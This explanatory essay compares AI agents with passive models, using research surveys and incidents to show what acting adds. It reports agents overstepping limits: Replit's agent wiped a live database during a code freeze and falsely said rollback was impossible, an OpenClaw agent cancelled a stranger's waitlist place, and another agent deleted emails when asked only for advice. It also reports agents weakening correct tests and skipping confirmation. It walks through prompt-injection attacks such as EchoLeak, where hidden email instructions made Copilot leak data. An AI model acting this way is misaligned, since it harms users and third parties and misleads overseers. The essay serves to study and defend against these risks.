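# AI agents and passive AI models: the risks that come with acting, and the case for agents

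## What separates an agent from a model that only answers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through tools, with limited supervision. A tool is a function the system can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. A non-agentic system, or passive model, returns an output and stops, so it affects the world only if a person or another program acts on that output. Most current agents and most chatbots are built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, and an agent and a chatbot can run on the same model.

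Much of the debate about AI risk now concerns what the ability to act adds. In any particular case, it helps to ask whether a system that only answers would have caused the same harm, and whether it would have delivered the same benefit.

### Agency as a matter of degree

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) was published before today's kind of agent was widely used. It names four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination, rather than drawing a line between agents and everything else. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as though built for a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning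 is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the results, follows the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the searching itself. This saves the user work, because they no longer need to specify which papers matter. But they also lose control because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they may no longer be able to do so.

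One objection to describing AI systems as having agency is that it lets companies avoid responsibility, and some scholars call AI agency a myth that hides human decisions and labour. Chan and colleagues shared the worry but didn't think it was a reason to avoid the word "agency". People can be held responsible for what their systems do, just as the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They thought that avoiding the word would only make it harder to notice when people are handing over control.

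In their 2023 OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues also found no clear line. They graded systems by four characteristics: the complexity of their goals, the complexity of their environments, their adaptability, and how far they can work without supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate's later *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the cyber agencies of four allied countries, defines agentic AI by almost the same four.

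A sliding scale is awkward for deciding whether a given product counts as an agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that is easier to check. A person sets a high-level goal, and the system splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and repeats, with human checks much less frequent than actions. The US standards institute NIST classifies systems by their effects. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems whose actions make persistent changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots that nobody has set up to act autonomously.

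### The loop

A language model produces only text, but it can pay a bill through tool calling. As *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes, the model writes text in a set format that names an action, and a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, carries the action out.

In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles a context from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. It sends this context to the model, which works out a next step and returns a tool call. If the user's permissions allow the call, the harness executes it and adds the result to the context. It then sends the longer context back, and the model uses the result to produce its next call. This continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a stopping rule. The programmer Simon Willison describes an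 agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

A system needs a feedback loop to count as an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) excludes single model calls and fixed automation scripts from its definition of an agent, because neither revises its behaviour as observations change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same rule.

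Agency therefore belongs to the whole system. The model by itself keeps no context between runs, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that it becomes an agent only once engineers add what it lacks, at minimum memory and tools. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives an example from the documentation for Anthropic's coding product, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. In a plain chat window, the same model only answers the user.

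*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators cannot credit a benchmark score to the model alone, because redesigning the interface changes what the same class of model can accomplish. Likewise, testing a model in a chat window gives limited evidence about the harm it could do with access to a company's accounts. More hopefully, a developer can remove a single dangerous ability by restricting that access, without retraining the model.

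### One email, two systems

Suppose a supplier writes to a company to say that its bank account has changed and asks for the next payment to go to the new one.

An accounts clerk pastes the message into a chatbot and asks for help. The passive model drafts a courteous reply that confirms the change. The clerk can send the draft, throw it away, or call the supplier on a number already on file. The clerk must still open the accounting system and type in the new details before money can move.

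An agent instructed to deal with supplier correspondence would handle the same message in five tool calls. It reads the email, then looks up the supplier's record, which shows the old account number and an invoice due on Friday. It then overwrites the number, schedules the payment, and sends the same courteous reply. This saves an employee ten minutes if the supplier really has changed banks, and the time saved adds up across several hundred suppliers. But if a fraudster wrote the message, the payment is in the queue before any employee has read it.

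Both systems made the mistake of taking the email at face value. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, locates the difference in what happens next. A standalone model usually has little authority to change other systems, so many of its failures end at the output unless a person or another component acts on it. Here the passive model leaves a person between the error and the money, but that protection depends on the person's attention. A hurried clerk may well trust the draft and type in the fraudster's number.

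### Six properties and what each adds

When a model can use tools, its mistakes can become wrong actions as well as wrong sentences. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They describe incorrect arguments as the most common failure when an agent executes a reasonable plan. The agent chooses the right operation but applies it to the wrong recipient or account. They cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which even the safest agent showed tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. Those models are long out of date, so the rate is a poor guide to current ones. Such errors still matter because a filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

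Standing authority means the permissions and credentials an agent holds and can use without asking again. The agent in the example could pay because somebody had given it access to the payment system, perhaps months earlier and for different invoices. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the permissions its present task needs. But Baek and colleagues note that individually permitted operations can combine into a sequence that nobody authorised. The agent is allowed to update a supplier's record and to pay a supplier according to its record, and the fraud requires only that it do the first and then the second.

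An agent can also have persistent state, such as memory, files or settings that outlast one session and shape its later behaviour. Without it, the agent would have to relearn a company's habits every session, which would be tiresome for users. But a false account number in the agent's memory can misdirect invoices for months, even after someone has deleted the email it came from.

Errors accumulate over long unattended runs. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and steps are independent, it completes a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). This calculation leaves out two effects. The loop gives agents a chance to notice and repair mistakes, but an early mistake can also lead later steps astray. Asking a person to approve the important steps is an obvious safeguard, but it can fail. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes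 in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year in which the company's red team, its in-house attackers, tried to break deployed agents. Getting around human approval was the failure they exploited most consistently. People grew tired of consenting, or approved a series of small steps, none of which looked worth stopping.

Exposure to outside content matters because, as Syed and colleagues explain, current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. A chatbot with web search has the same weakness, but an agent reads far more outside material and can act on it in the same run.

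These risks spread when agents interact. If the accounts agent accepts requests from a purchasing agent, an attacker may need to fool only the purchasing agent. Microsoft's red team describes compromised agents that claim a false identity or inflated permissions, and a coordinating agent that fails to verify these claims. Baek and colleagues warn that shared memory can also carry a false belief to agents that never received the original message.

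People want agents for these same properties. Shavit and colleagues expect that a model will answer some questions much more accurately if it can browse and revise its searches after seeing the results. They also suggest that a program that only classifies images makes a radiologist slightly faster, whereas one that also compiles reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions could free enough time for the radiologist to see many more patients. The white paper gives no measurements to support these conjectures, but a program that only classifies images clearly could not compile reports or ask follow-up questions.

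### Attacks and accidents

Security here concerns harm caused by someone attacking or misusing a system, while safety concerns harm the system does on its own. The fraudulent email is a security problem. If the email is genuine but the agent overwrites the record of a different supplier with a similar name, that is a safety problem, though the company may lose the same sum.

Shavit and colleagues give an example of an agent causing harm without an attacker. A user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. Several people could have prevented the loss, including the model's developer, the company that let the agent buy without approval, and the user who delegated the purchase, so each can blame the others.

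Some published schemes classify failures by the type of damage rather than by cause. In Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity is a security failure, and harm to users or society at large is usually a safety failure. NIST counts misbehaviour by an uncompromised model as a security risk when it threatens those same three properties. Cause seems more useful for comparing incidents, because different causes need different remedies. Keeping attackers out, for example, does not stop an agent from confusing two suppliers.

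Li and colleagues found that benchmarks disproportionately test outside pressure, such as attacks, and neglect failures that arise within the agent, so a small number of published accidents is weak evidence that accidents are rare.

### New, amplified or inherited

Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy separates novel failures, which nobody had observed in non-agentic generative AI, from existing ones that matter more in agents. A sharper test sorts risks into three classes. A risk is new if an agent can cause the harm without a person acting on its output, whereas a passive model could not. It is amplified if a passive model poses it to a lesser degree, and inherited if it is the same in both.

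Agents inherit the risk of giving false information from models that only answer. If a clerk asks how long the company has to pay a supplier, a chatbot or an agent could say sixty days when the contract allows thirty. Either way, the clerk is left with a wrong number. An agent creates a further risk when it schedules payments based on its own mistake.

Agents amplify the risk of leaking confidential documents. A passive model can disclose confidential text if someone has placed the text within its reach and the wrong person asks. An agent can also find a document itself and send it to a stranger, so more material is exposed and it can leak in more ways.

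The unwanted payment is new. No sentence that a passive model writes will move money until somebody, or something, acts on it.

The word "something" causes a problem for the test. A simple script might pay an invoice whenever a classifier returns the word "approve". No person acts on the output, but there is no loop, so there is no agent. The test detects directness of impact, one of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, which the script shares with an agent. The script lacks an agent's discretion because its programmer fixed in advance what would follow from each answer, which nobody did for the agent.

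### A disagreement about memory

Surveys from 2026 differ on how new these risks are. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that the risks they survey are "not exclusive to agentic systems", though much more severe there. An injected instruction that would make a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent run unauthorised code. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) says that agents inherit the model's existing threats, which the agent's architecture may amplify. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) covers risks that are either unique to agents or significantly amplified in them.

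Li and colleagues disagree when it comes to memory, describing failures that stateless models, which keep nothing between interactions, cannot have. Some of these failures need no attacker. For instance, when an agent's context fills up, the harness may summarise it to make room. If the summary drops an instruction to confirm before acting, the agent continues without it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) also says that failures of lasting memory are not single-turn prompt problems. Microsoft, however, had listed memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious content in an agent's memory, among the existing failures that agents amplify.

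Experiments give the memory camp some support. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared agents with and without memory and found that those with memory consistently committed more violations. Its main experiment kept the test inputs fixed while the stored history grew. Violations tended to increase, chiefly because of the amount of stored content. The size of the effect depended heavily on design, and systems that retrieved broadly from the past did worse than those that favoured recent material.

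In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) tested six frontier models and found unsafe behavior without any attacker involved. Users reasonably asked agents to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, and the agents then skipped both confirmation and verification on later high-stakes tasks. In another experiment, agents took notes while legitimately repairing outdated software tests, and the notes led them to weaken correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. The high-stakes tasks were simulated, so the results do not show how often this happens in real work. But the comparison of sessions with and without memory suggests that the model alone was not the cause.

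Much of the dispute depends on what one compares an agent with. These failures are new by definition if the comparison is with a stateless model. But some chatbots also have memory, and a chatbot that remembers something false will give skewed answers next week without being an agent. A corrupted memory looks like an amplified risk when an agent is compared with that chatbot. Skipped confirmation is harder to describe that way, because a system that only answers has no action to confirm.

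## Instructions hidden in an email: Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office software. It searches the employee's mailbox, files and chat history, then gives the language model whatever looks relevant along with the question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found that an outsider could exploit this search with a single email to make Copilot leak confidential material. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Qi and colleagues cite it in their survey as an example of how a failure in a connected assistant can do direct damage.

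### One email, no click

Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a work question and its search brings up the email along with internal documents. The model then follows the email's instructions as though the employee had given them. It picks out sensitive details and writes an answer that causes the employee's software to send them to the attacker's server. The answer doesn't mention the email, and the employee sees at worst what looks like a broken image.

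Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim never has to open a link or an attachment. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account of the attack. Ravia writes that the attack could expose anything in the model's context, which included the chat history, details such as the user's name, and whatever Copilot had fetched from email, stored files or Teams conversations. That is less than the company's whole archive, since one answer draws on only part of it. But Ravia knew of no setting a customer's administrators could have changed to prevent the leak.

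Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack. Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, a safeguard that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on which outside addresses the page could contact. The researchers got past all three. The email was especially hard to filter because, as Ravia points out, its instructions could pass for instructions to the human recipient, which are common in office email.

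Aim reported the flaw privately. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May, and Aim published on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix a flaw of this kind, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to work out which of its teams should handle something so new.

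Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none either. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from a production system, but researchers did this as a test, so the case is evidence of what an attacker could have done. The two companies had opposite interests in how alarming the flaw sounded, since Microsoft sells Copilot and Aim sells protection against such attacks.

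*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). According to both records, an attacker needed no account and no action from the user.

Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot collect material from the inbox and put it behind a link. The victim still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another critical disclosure flaw, from June 2026, which required a user action, unlike EchoLeak. Microsoft had already fixed it and reported no exploitation.

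### Instructions and data in one stream

Software engineers met a similar problem decades ago in databases. Many websites used to build a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it, so a visitor who typed a fragment of a command into a form could make the database execute it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of database commands. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

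A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

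Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to give more weight to its user's instructions. Both measures help, but the label is more text for the model to interpret, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV. Gruss compares the result to a person who does everything he reads.

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, because both mix trusted and untrusted material. David C thinks the comparison has become dangerous because security staff who know SQL injection may assume that prompt injection can be fixed just as completely, and build their systems accordingly.

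David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the "confused deputy". This is a component that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Here, Copilot could open company files that the outsider could not. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy by making it check who is asking. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no dependable way to make that check.

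### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Five days after the EchoLeak disclosure, Willison (2025) explained in a post, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, that such theft is possible when a system can read private data, takes in content that an attacker may have written, and has a way to send information out.

Attackers have a much harder time stealing data from a system with only two of these capabilities. If the system never reads outside content, an attacker cannot send it instructions. If it has no access to private data, an attacker who takes it over will find little worth stealing. If it cannot communicate with the outside, an attacker can make it collect private data but has no way to receive that data.

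Copilot had all three, although its outward channel was unintended. Willison warns that almost any outside connection can leak data, including loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. He lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this type since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. Vendors promptly fixed nearly all of these flaws, usually by closing the route the data took out. Such a fix stops the theft, but the model still can't distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's.

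Users can also create the combination themselves by installing add-on tools. Many assistants now accept these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. Someone might install one tool that reads email and another that fetches web pages, each reasonable on its own. Willison notes that a single tool can provide the whole combination. GitHub's official MCP tool could read public reports that anyone could file, access private code, and publish changes.

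Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

The third property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's, which matters for the accounts agent in the earlier example. The fraudster who sends false bank details doesn't want information from the company, but needs the agent to change a record and make a payment.

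Removing any one of the properties takes something away from the user. Meta works through the case of an email assistant:

- To avoid untrusted input, the assistant reads messages only from senders the user trusts. It can no longer summarise an enquiry from a new customer, which may be the message that most needs a quick answer.
- To avoid private data, the assistant works in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it. This is safe, but the assistant can't help with the user's actual inbox.
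- To limit outward action, the assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes. Most of the usefulness survives here, at the price of the user's time and attention.

Which capability an agent can most easily give up depends on its job. Meta's web research assistant works without private data, because it can look things up with little information about the user. Its travel assistant needs both the user's details and the open web, so it asks for confirmation before it books anything or pays a deposit. A coding agent that works on internal systems at high speed would be pointless if a person had to approve each step, so Meta restricts what it reads.

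Meta acknowledges that users may approve warnings without reading them, and that the rule does not fit some popular uses, such as background processes with nobody present to approve anything. The rule also does not address an agent's own mistakes.

### How little agency the attack needed

Goldman's article calls Copilot an agent. Ravia calls it a RAG-based chatbot, which fits better because Copilot was answering the employee's question and, as Reddy and Gujral note, could not send an email by itself. The data leaked because the program displaying the answer automatically sent a request to an outside server.

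A system that only answers can therefore cause this harm, provided that it can search private material and that some other program acts on its output. Such a system can also provide the benefit, since an employee who wants to know where a project stands can get a summary of thirty messages without opening them. A company that had banned agents and kept its chatbots would have been just as exposed to EchoLeak. The case is therefore weak evidence against agents in particular, but much better evidence that they are built on a component that strangers can give instructions to.

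The more an agent can do, the more those strangers can ask it to do. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the system's tools. For Copilot, the worst was that the attacker could read whatever one employee could read. An attacker could redirect payments through the accounts agent, or delete files through an agent that manages them. A coding agent can write and run programs, and Gruss told Goldman that his team had run malicious code on developers' machines in earlier research on such agents. If an agent has lasting memory, the injected text can also stay there and affect later sessions.

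An agent's ability to act also makes it harder to block the route by which data leaks. Microsoft could block the unintended route in Copilot without removing anything users wanted. In June 2025, researchers reported a related flaw, ShadowLeak, to OpenAI. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, which carries out long research tasks on the web and which some users had connected to their Gmail accounts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how a crafted email could make the system find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. Deep Research needed to visit websites to do its job, so OpenAI could not simply switch that ability off. The request carrying the data also came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the victim's computer might record nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence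 that anyone used it against the public.

### One attempt and many

Much of the evidence on success rates comes from public contests in which outsiders try to hijack agents in simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, describes a benchmark built from one such contest. The organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks, which covered 44 deployment settings, against 19 leading models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. After roughly 10 to 100 attack queries per behaviour, most agents had engaged in nearly every forbidden behaviour tested.

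That result describes a determined attacker with a stock of proven material. It says little about the chance that any one attempt will work.

A contest devoted to indirect injection produced a figure closer to that. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in scenarios that covered tool use, coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. For some pairs of model and behaviour, nobody found an attack that worked.

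Even a model that resists all but 0.5% of attacks can leave a mailbox poorly protected, because anyone in the world can write to it and an attacker can easily try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times against the most resistant model would succeed at least once about 39% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Against the least resistant model, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of success, and a hundred would make it almost certain. Real attempts are not independent. The calculation understates the risk when contestants learn from each failure, and overstates it when nobody can break a scenario, however often they try. The averages also include clumsy attempts by beginners.

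These rates go out of date quickly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, the security company Gray Swan held further rounds of its indirect-injection contest in April, June, July and August 2026. Gray Swan built the contest with British and American government institutes and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the scenarios, attackers try to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or move money.

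The report also describes a three-week bounty programme against the harnesses of products that people use. This is closer to the conditions of EchoLeak, where the researchers had to defeat Microsoft's filters as well as the model. Testing the model alone can overstate the risk by leaving out safeguards that would have stopped an attack, or understate it by leaving out openings like the one in Copilot's display software.

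### Filters and training

Developers try to lower the success rate of these attacks by training models to put the user's instructions above anything in retrieved text, marking outside content as data, and running separate classifiers that look for injected instructions. David C recommends techniques that make an attack harder, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

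Willison takes a harsher view of these filters. Vendors often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. His standard makes sense for a system with valuable data and a patient attacker, who needs to get only one message through. It seems too severe for a system whose worst failure is a bad summary, where blocking most attacks may be enough.

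Published tests can also overstate how well filters work. Developers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, but a real attacker studies the defence and then designs an attack to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against attacks adapted to them, using automated attacks and a human contest with ten models and five defences. The contest used tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent an ordinary job and places an attacker's competing instructions in the material it has to read. Attackers who adapted to the defences got past them, so blocking existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence will block new ones.

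Even so, lowering the rate is useful, because an attacker who fails many times before succeeding leaves traces that can warn the company. David C suggests that companies watch for failed tool calls as an early sign that someone is refining an attack.

### Limiting what an injection can trigger

Other defences are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled, and use ordinary software to limit what it can do then. David C passes on a simple version from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to a person's level when it processes information from that person. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its payment system, so it shouldn't let a model use that system while reading the stranger's email.

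David C also points to CaMeL, one of the first major designs of this kind, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The other extracts facts from the untrusted material but has no tools. A conventional program then carries out the steps, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks fixed rules before every tool call.

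Suppose an employee asks such a system to find a supplier's latest email and draft a reply. The program contains only those steps before any model reads the email, so the system won't carry out an instruction in the email to make a payment. The second model may well be misled, but it can only return text. A false account number could still end up in the draft. If the employee had also asked for a payment, the system would need a rule against taking account details from an incoming email. CaMeL can enforce that rule, but somebody has to think of it and write it.

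Debenedetti and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, against 84% for an undefended system. The seven-point loss is modest on this benchmark, but it will be larger in jobs where the right next step depends on what a document says, because the design gets its security from deciding the steps beforehand. Developers also have to do more work to build such a system, and Willison notes that designs for developers do not help users who combine tools on their own.

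### Whether the problem can be solved

David C, writing for the NCSC, concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He advises organisations to treat it as a permanent risk, to reduce its likelihood and impact, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His worry comes from the history of SQL injection, which people first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. Companies are now adding language models to their products at a similar pace.

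Others had been more hopeful earlier in 2025. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would need a fundamental redesign, but he thought it was possible, either with models that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data or with mandatory controls around the models. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models, but it intends its rule to apply only until research allows systems to detect and refuse injections reliably. Neither Gruss nor Meta offers a method that already does this.

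David C's argument depends on how current models work, so it does not rule out a future model that keeps instructions and data apart. But separating them would solve only part of the problem, because people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. An employee may forward a customer's email and say "please deal with this". The customer's request is then both data and an instruction, and the assistant has to judge whether the customer is entitled to what they ask for.

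## A deleted database: Replit's coding agent, 2025

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Unlike EchoLeak, which depended on an outsider trying to steal something, this incident involved no attacker.

Replit is an online service for vibe coding, which means building software by describing it in ordinary language. Its agent writes the code, tests it and helps put the app online. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using the agent to build an app for that community. He loved it at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had a prototype within a few hours, and that a week in he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

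### The user's account

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a way to protect production systems, which hold live data and serve real users. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

According to SaaStr, the agent "panicked" and issued destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. "Panicked" is a figure of speech that explains little, but the set-up explains more. Unknown to Lemkin, the test and live versions of his app shared a single database, so a command meant for one would also affect the other.

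The best-known detail of the story is that Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it is unclear what the warnings were about. SaaStr describes them as warnings against changing code during the freeze. The Register quotes his remark about them just after describing a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. According to both accounts, he had forbidden changes without his permission.

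The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, and that rollback, the feature that returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data. He tried rollback anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked.

The technology site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already listed database changes among the things that rollback reverses. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it probably gave a confident answer without the relevant information, as language models often do. A chatbot could have given the same wrong answer, and a user who believed it might have given up on the data.

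Press reports also quoted messages in which the agent called the deletion a catastrophic error of judgement. Those messages are poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database. When a user asks for an explanation, a language model writes a plausible one based on the conversation so far, which in this case included the user's furious messages.

Lemkin went back to work on the app and tried to impose another freeze. On 20 July he posted that there was no way to enforce one on such services. By his account, the agent broke the new freeze seconds after that post.

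### The company's account

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged the agent's failure and called it "unacceptable", according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. What is known about the sequence of events still comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, since Replit's posts deal mainly with repairs. Accounts differ on who restored the data. The software company Tessl credits Replit, but Vanlightly, who writes about software engineering, says that Lemkin ran the rollback himself, against the agent's advice. Lemkin's post of 19 July fits Vanlightly's version better.

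Replit's main fix was to give each app separate databases for development and live data, beginning with a trial version for new apps. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* also described fuller checkpoints for rollback, better use of the company's documentation by the agent, and a planned chat-only mode in which users could discuss a project without the agent changing it.

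Separating the databases should help most, because an agent confined to the development copy can't delete live records even if it misreads or ignores an instruction. SaaStr doubted that the chat-only mode would enforce a freeze. The mode would protect a project only while the user kept it on.

That mode makes the agent a passive model while it is on, so it shows fairly exactly what Lemkin would have gained and lost with a passive model. The model might have suggested the same destructive command, but someone would have had to run it. Lemkin might have run it anyway, since people choose vibe coding partly to avoid reading commands, but he would have had a chance to stop. He would also have had to put all the code in place himself, and probably would not have had a prototype in a few hours.

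### A place in a gym class

Lemkin recovered the lost records through a rollback because they were his own and Replit had kept a copy. An Australian case reported in August 2026 ended without such a recovery.

A man named Andrew found booking popular gym classes a chore, so he gave the job to an agent built with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a user's accounts and apps. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which follows a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on a waiting list, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It reported that it had cancelled the first person's place on the list as a test, and that he was now third.

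Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The booking system checked customers' identities before letting them make a reservation or join a waiting list, but not before cancelling, so the agent could remove a stranger but couldn't put them back. Rejoining would put that person at the end of the queue, and apparently nobody told them what had happened.

Reports disagree about how far Andrew prompted this. The Next Web says the cancellation came before he asked about the list. The Indian Express article *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, which draws on the same ABC report, says he asked first. The order matters because the security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could provide. In both versions, Andrew had not told the agent to cancel anyone's place. There is little independent confirmation.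 The booking company said it does not discuss security matters, and Anthropic did not respond to the ABC.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), also relying on the ABC, described this behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system reaches its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. A passive model could at most have told Andrew how to cancel a stranger's place, and he would have had to send the request himself, knowing what it would do.

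ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which messages in her overflowing inbox she should delete or archive. The agent began deleting them. Yue had asked only for advice, which a passive model could have given without being able to delete anything.

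### Helpful actions that go too far

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the company's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour to distinguish two causes that don't involve an attacker. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a password it happened to find. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, such as when it assumes a shared resource is a private test copy.

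One user in the log said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent set out to delete the branches on the team's server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

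Lemkin's agent may have made either kind of error, or both. A more serious charge is that an agent recognised a limit and deliberately crossed it to pursue its goal. The 2026 case of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face is better evidence for that charge.

In all these cases the agent already had the access it needed. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and the agent kept its permission to alter the database. The Next Web cites a journalist who now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. That probably helps, but like Lemkin's freeze, it is an instruction that leaves the agent's access unchanged.

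### The arithmetic of long runs

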